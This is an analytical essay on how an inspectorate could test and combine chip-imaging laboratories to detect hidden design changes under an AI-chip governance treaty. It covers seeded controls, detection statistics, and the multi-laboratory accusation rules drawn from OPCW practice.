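*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 German study by Puschner and colleagues, is the best starting point. A red team made 40 secret changes in the design files, and a blue team imaged the chips and used software to look for the differences. The blue team found 37 of the changes, with about 500 false alarms.

The study was affordable because the red team altered the file instead of the chip. If the red team deletes a small circuit from the file, the real chip appears to contain an extra one, and the blue team sees the same mismatch that a malicious fab would have caused. The organiser of a chip test could do the same and would need no special masks.

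The result is less conclusive than it sounds because the test included only forty changes. A laboratory with a true detection rate of only 82% would still do this well about one time in twenty. At a minute each, one person could review the study's 500 false alarms in a working day, but those from a chip with a billion cells would take about three years. A tired reviewer will dismiss some real changes along with the false alarms, so the test has to score the laboratory's final report, after people have reviewed the software's output.

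A chip test could have four parts:

| Part | What each laboratory receives | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Six loose dies from similar commercial products | Which dies share a layout, with the size and number of computing blocks |
| Settings | Four dies with one layout and different fuses | Which blocks are switched off on each |
| Control | Three copies of a test die, and its design file with 46 changes | The place and nature of each change |
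| Custody | A sealed box in which one die doesn't match its infrared record | That it noticed before it began cutting |

The organiser could buy the dies for the first two parts from ordinary suppliers if it carefully determined their contents first. The OPCW's proficiency tests cover custody, according to its *Designated Laboratories*, so this test should too.

The control part is the hardest to supply. It should use a process close to the leading edge, because Puschner and colleagues missed changes only on the smallest process they tested, but no fab would give ten laboratories the design files of a commercial chip. The parties could instead have a fab make a small test die on a shared prototype wafer. The die would contain only the required governance control, whose layout the parties have already agreed on. The laboratories would still see some of the fab's building blocks, but only the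 few hundred that the control uses.

To be 95% confident that a laboratory finds at least 90% of changes of the kind tested, the inspectorate needs 29 test changes if the laboratory must find every one, or 46 if it may miss one. A laboratory with a 90% detection rate would find all 29 less than 5% of the time. The changes have to include added cells, missing cells, rerouted wires, and cells swapped for others of the same size. The test can't include changes to the silicon's doping, because ordinary microscope images would not show them on the real chip.

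No practical test can measure how often a laboratory wrongly accuses a compliant operator. Each die yields only one verdict, so showing with 95% confidence that false verdicts occur on fewer than 2% of compliant dies would take 149 such dies without an error. Fully imaging each die takes 25 days, so the test would occupy one imaging line for about ten years.

Whoever prepares the test knows the answers. In the OPCW's fifty-eighth round, South Korea's other designated laboratory did not take part, either because of a rule or by chance. For chips, one bloc could prepare a pool of 200 possible changes, and the organiser could draw 46 of them at random when it sends out the files. A laboratory that had seen the pool beforehand would still have an advantage, so the blocs should take turns preparing it.

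### Seeded chips in routine work

A proficiency test measures a laboratory's best work, which may be better than its routine work. To check the routine work, an inspectorate can mix altered chips in with the ordinary samples, as the notes in *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* suggest. In that sketch, a cryptographic commitment fixes in advance which chips are altered, and the organiser reveals the list only after the analysts have published their results.

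The workshop's participants saw a drawback to testing laboratories with altered chips, which is that the chip's manufacturer would have to cooperate. It would then have altered masks at hand and know which chips the analysts should fail. This is a bigger problem under a treaty, where the manufacturer is the operator under inspection.

The analyst who misses an altered chip is the easier of the two unsettled cases. A single miss proves little, because an honest laboratory that finds 90% of violations has a 41% chance of missing at least one of five seeded chips. Repeated testing mostly solves this problem. Suppose another laboratory does the full work on only half its samples and reports the rest as compliant, so that it finds 45% of violations. The inspectorate could investigate any laboratory that misses six or more of 20 seeded chips. It would then investigate the honest laboratory about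 1% of the time and fail to investigate the careless one less than 1% of the time.

Twenty full analyses cost $4 million to $10 million at NDIA's 2017 prices, which an inspectorate could spread over several years for each laboratory.

The other open case is when an analyst reports a fault in a chip that nobody altered. The inspectorate should treat the report as a possible violation by the operator and send matched dies to a second laboratory. It should count the report against the analyst only if the second laboratory finds nothing, and even then lightly. Otherwise laboratories would learn that it is risky to report unexpected findings, which are what the inspectorate pays them for.

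The inspectorate could make seeding much cheaper by planting a few small changes in the design file that accompanies every real sample. The laboratory would report all the differences it found between the sample and the file, and the inspectorate would strike out the ones it had planted. Each analysis would measure the laboratory's attention without extra imaging. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a harmless bag.

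This has several weaknesses:

- It needs the design file, so it can't test a quick check of the floorplan.
- Two laboratories that received different files for the same chip could compare them and find the planted changes without looking at the chip, so all laboratories should get the same changes for a given design.
- An official could protect an operator by claiming that a real difference was a planted one. A sealed list with a digest, deposited before the analysis, would prevent that.

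Nobody seems to have tried it with chips, but it would be easy to try with the published images from the German study.

### What a second laboratory adds

Suppose a laboratory catches 90% of prohibited dies and wrongly flags 2% of compliant ones. If it analyses 500 compliant samples in a year, it will make about 10 false accusations. If an accusation requires a second, independent laboratory to flag the same sample, false accusations fall to 500 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.2 a year, and detection falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

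| Rule for an accusation | Detection | False accusations in 500 compliant samples | Analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory flags the sample | 90% | 10 | 500 |
| A second laboratory confirms what the first flagged | 81% | 0.2 | 510 |
| Two laboratories analyse every sample, and a third decides when they differ | 97% | 0.6 | 1,020 |

The second rule adds only ten analyses and greatly reduces false accusations when violations are rare. If 5 of the 500 samples were prohibited, one laboratory alone would make about 14 accusations, more than two-thirds of them false. With confirmation, about 4 accusations would remain, each with about a 5% chance of being false. The third rule is the best in theory but doubles the work, so an inspectorate might reserve it for the samples that get full imaging.

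All these figures depend on the laboratories making their mistakes independently. If *r* is the chance that the second laboratory repeats a false flag raised by the first, there are 10 × *r* false accusations a year. For independent laboratories, *r* is 2%, which gives 0.2 a year. If the laboratories share the cause of half their mistakes, *r* is about 50%, which gives 5 a year.

Two laboratories analysing the same chip could easily make the same mistake for the same reason. Both may compare the die with a design file that lacks the fab's final adjustments, and therefore flag the same harmless shapes. They may use the same software, train it on the same pooled images or follow the same recipe for stripping the layers. The OPCW encourages its laboratories to exchange methods, and runs a programme that pairs laboratories and swaps staff between them. This improves the weaker laboratories, but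 probably also makes the mistakes that remain more alike across laboratories.

In the fifty-eighth OPCW test, the 25 regular participants failed to prove a chemical 16% of the time, averaged over all seven chemicals. If such failures were independent, two laboratories chosen at random would both fail on a given chemical about 2.6% of the time. But the average failure rate understates the risk for difficult chemicals. Nine of the 25 failed on one chemical, a breakdown product related to mustard gas, so the chance that two randomly chosen laboratories would both fail on it was 12%. An operator that wants to hide a change in a chip will look for a kind of change that every laboratory finds hard to detect, and then even the rule with three laboratories would miss it.

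One remedy is to have the two laboratories use different methods. One could compare the die with the design file, while the other compares it with a sealed reference die and never sees the file. Both methods can miss things, but an adjustment missing from the file would mislead only the first laboratory. Each laboratory would probably be less accurate than if it had both the file and the reference die.

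Political pressure undermines laboratories' independence, and better methods can't fix that. In 1998 Iraq dismissed the American laboratory's findings on the VX warheads as biased, and a second American laboratory would probably not have persuaded it. Two laboratories in allied countries may both feel pressure to report what their governments hope to hear. Pairing one laboratory from each side could help, but the rule for accusations then matters a great deal. If both laboratories must agree for an accusation, a host state that controls one of them can veto every accusation by having it clear every sample, and the chance of detection falls to zero.

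Adding a third laboratory in a neutral state prevents any one laboratory from vetoing a finding. If two of the three must flag a die and one laboratory never flags any, the other two would still catch 81% of prohibited dies. If a rival state controls one laboratory and makes it flag everything, a mistake by either honest laboratory is enough for a false accusation. That would happen about 20 times in 500 compliant samples, twice as often as with one honest laboratory. If each side controls one of the three, their votes cancel and the neutral laboratory decides every case, with 90% detection and 10 false accusations in 500 compliant samples. An inspectorate that suspects this should have a second neutral laboratory check the first one's findings before it accuses anyone.

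Blind controls can expose a laboratory that clears every sample or flags every sample, provided they include both altered dies and known compliant ones. A laboratory could also lie only about samples from one fab, which it could recognise from the layout. To catch this, the inspectorate would need controls made by that fab.

It also helps if governments don't know which laboratory to pressure. The OPCW does not disclose which designated laboratories take part in a given case, and binds them to confidentiality. A chip inspectorate could draw the laboratories at random, and only after the sample has left the host state. The OPCW has 29 laboratories on its list, but a chip network might have only three or four qualified to image a leading-edge control, which would make them easier to guess. In the Salisbury case, Lavrov named Spiez within two days of the OPCW's announcement, despite the OPCW's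 confidentiality rules.
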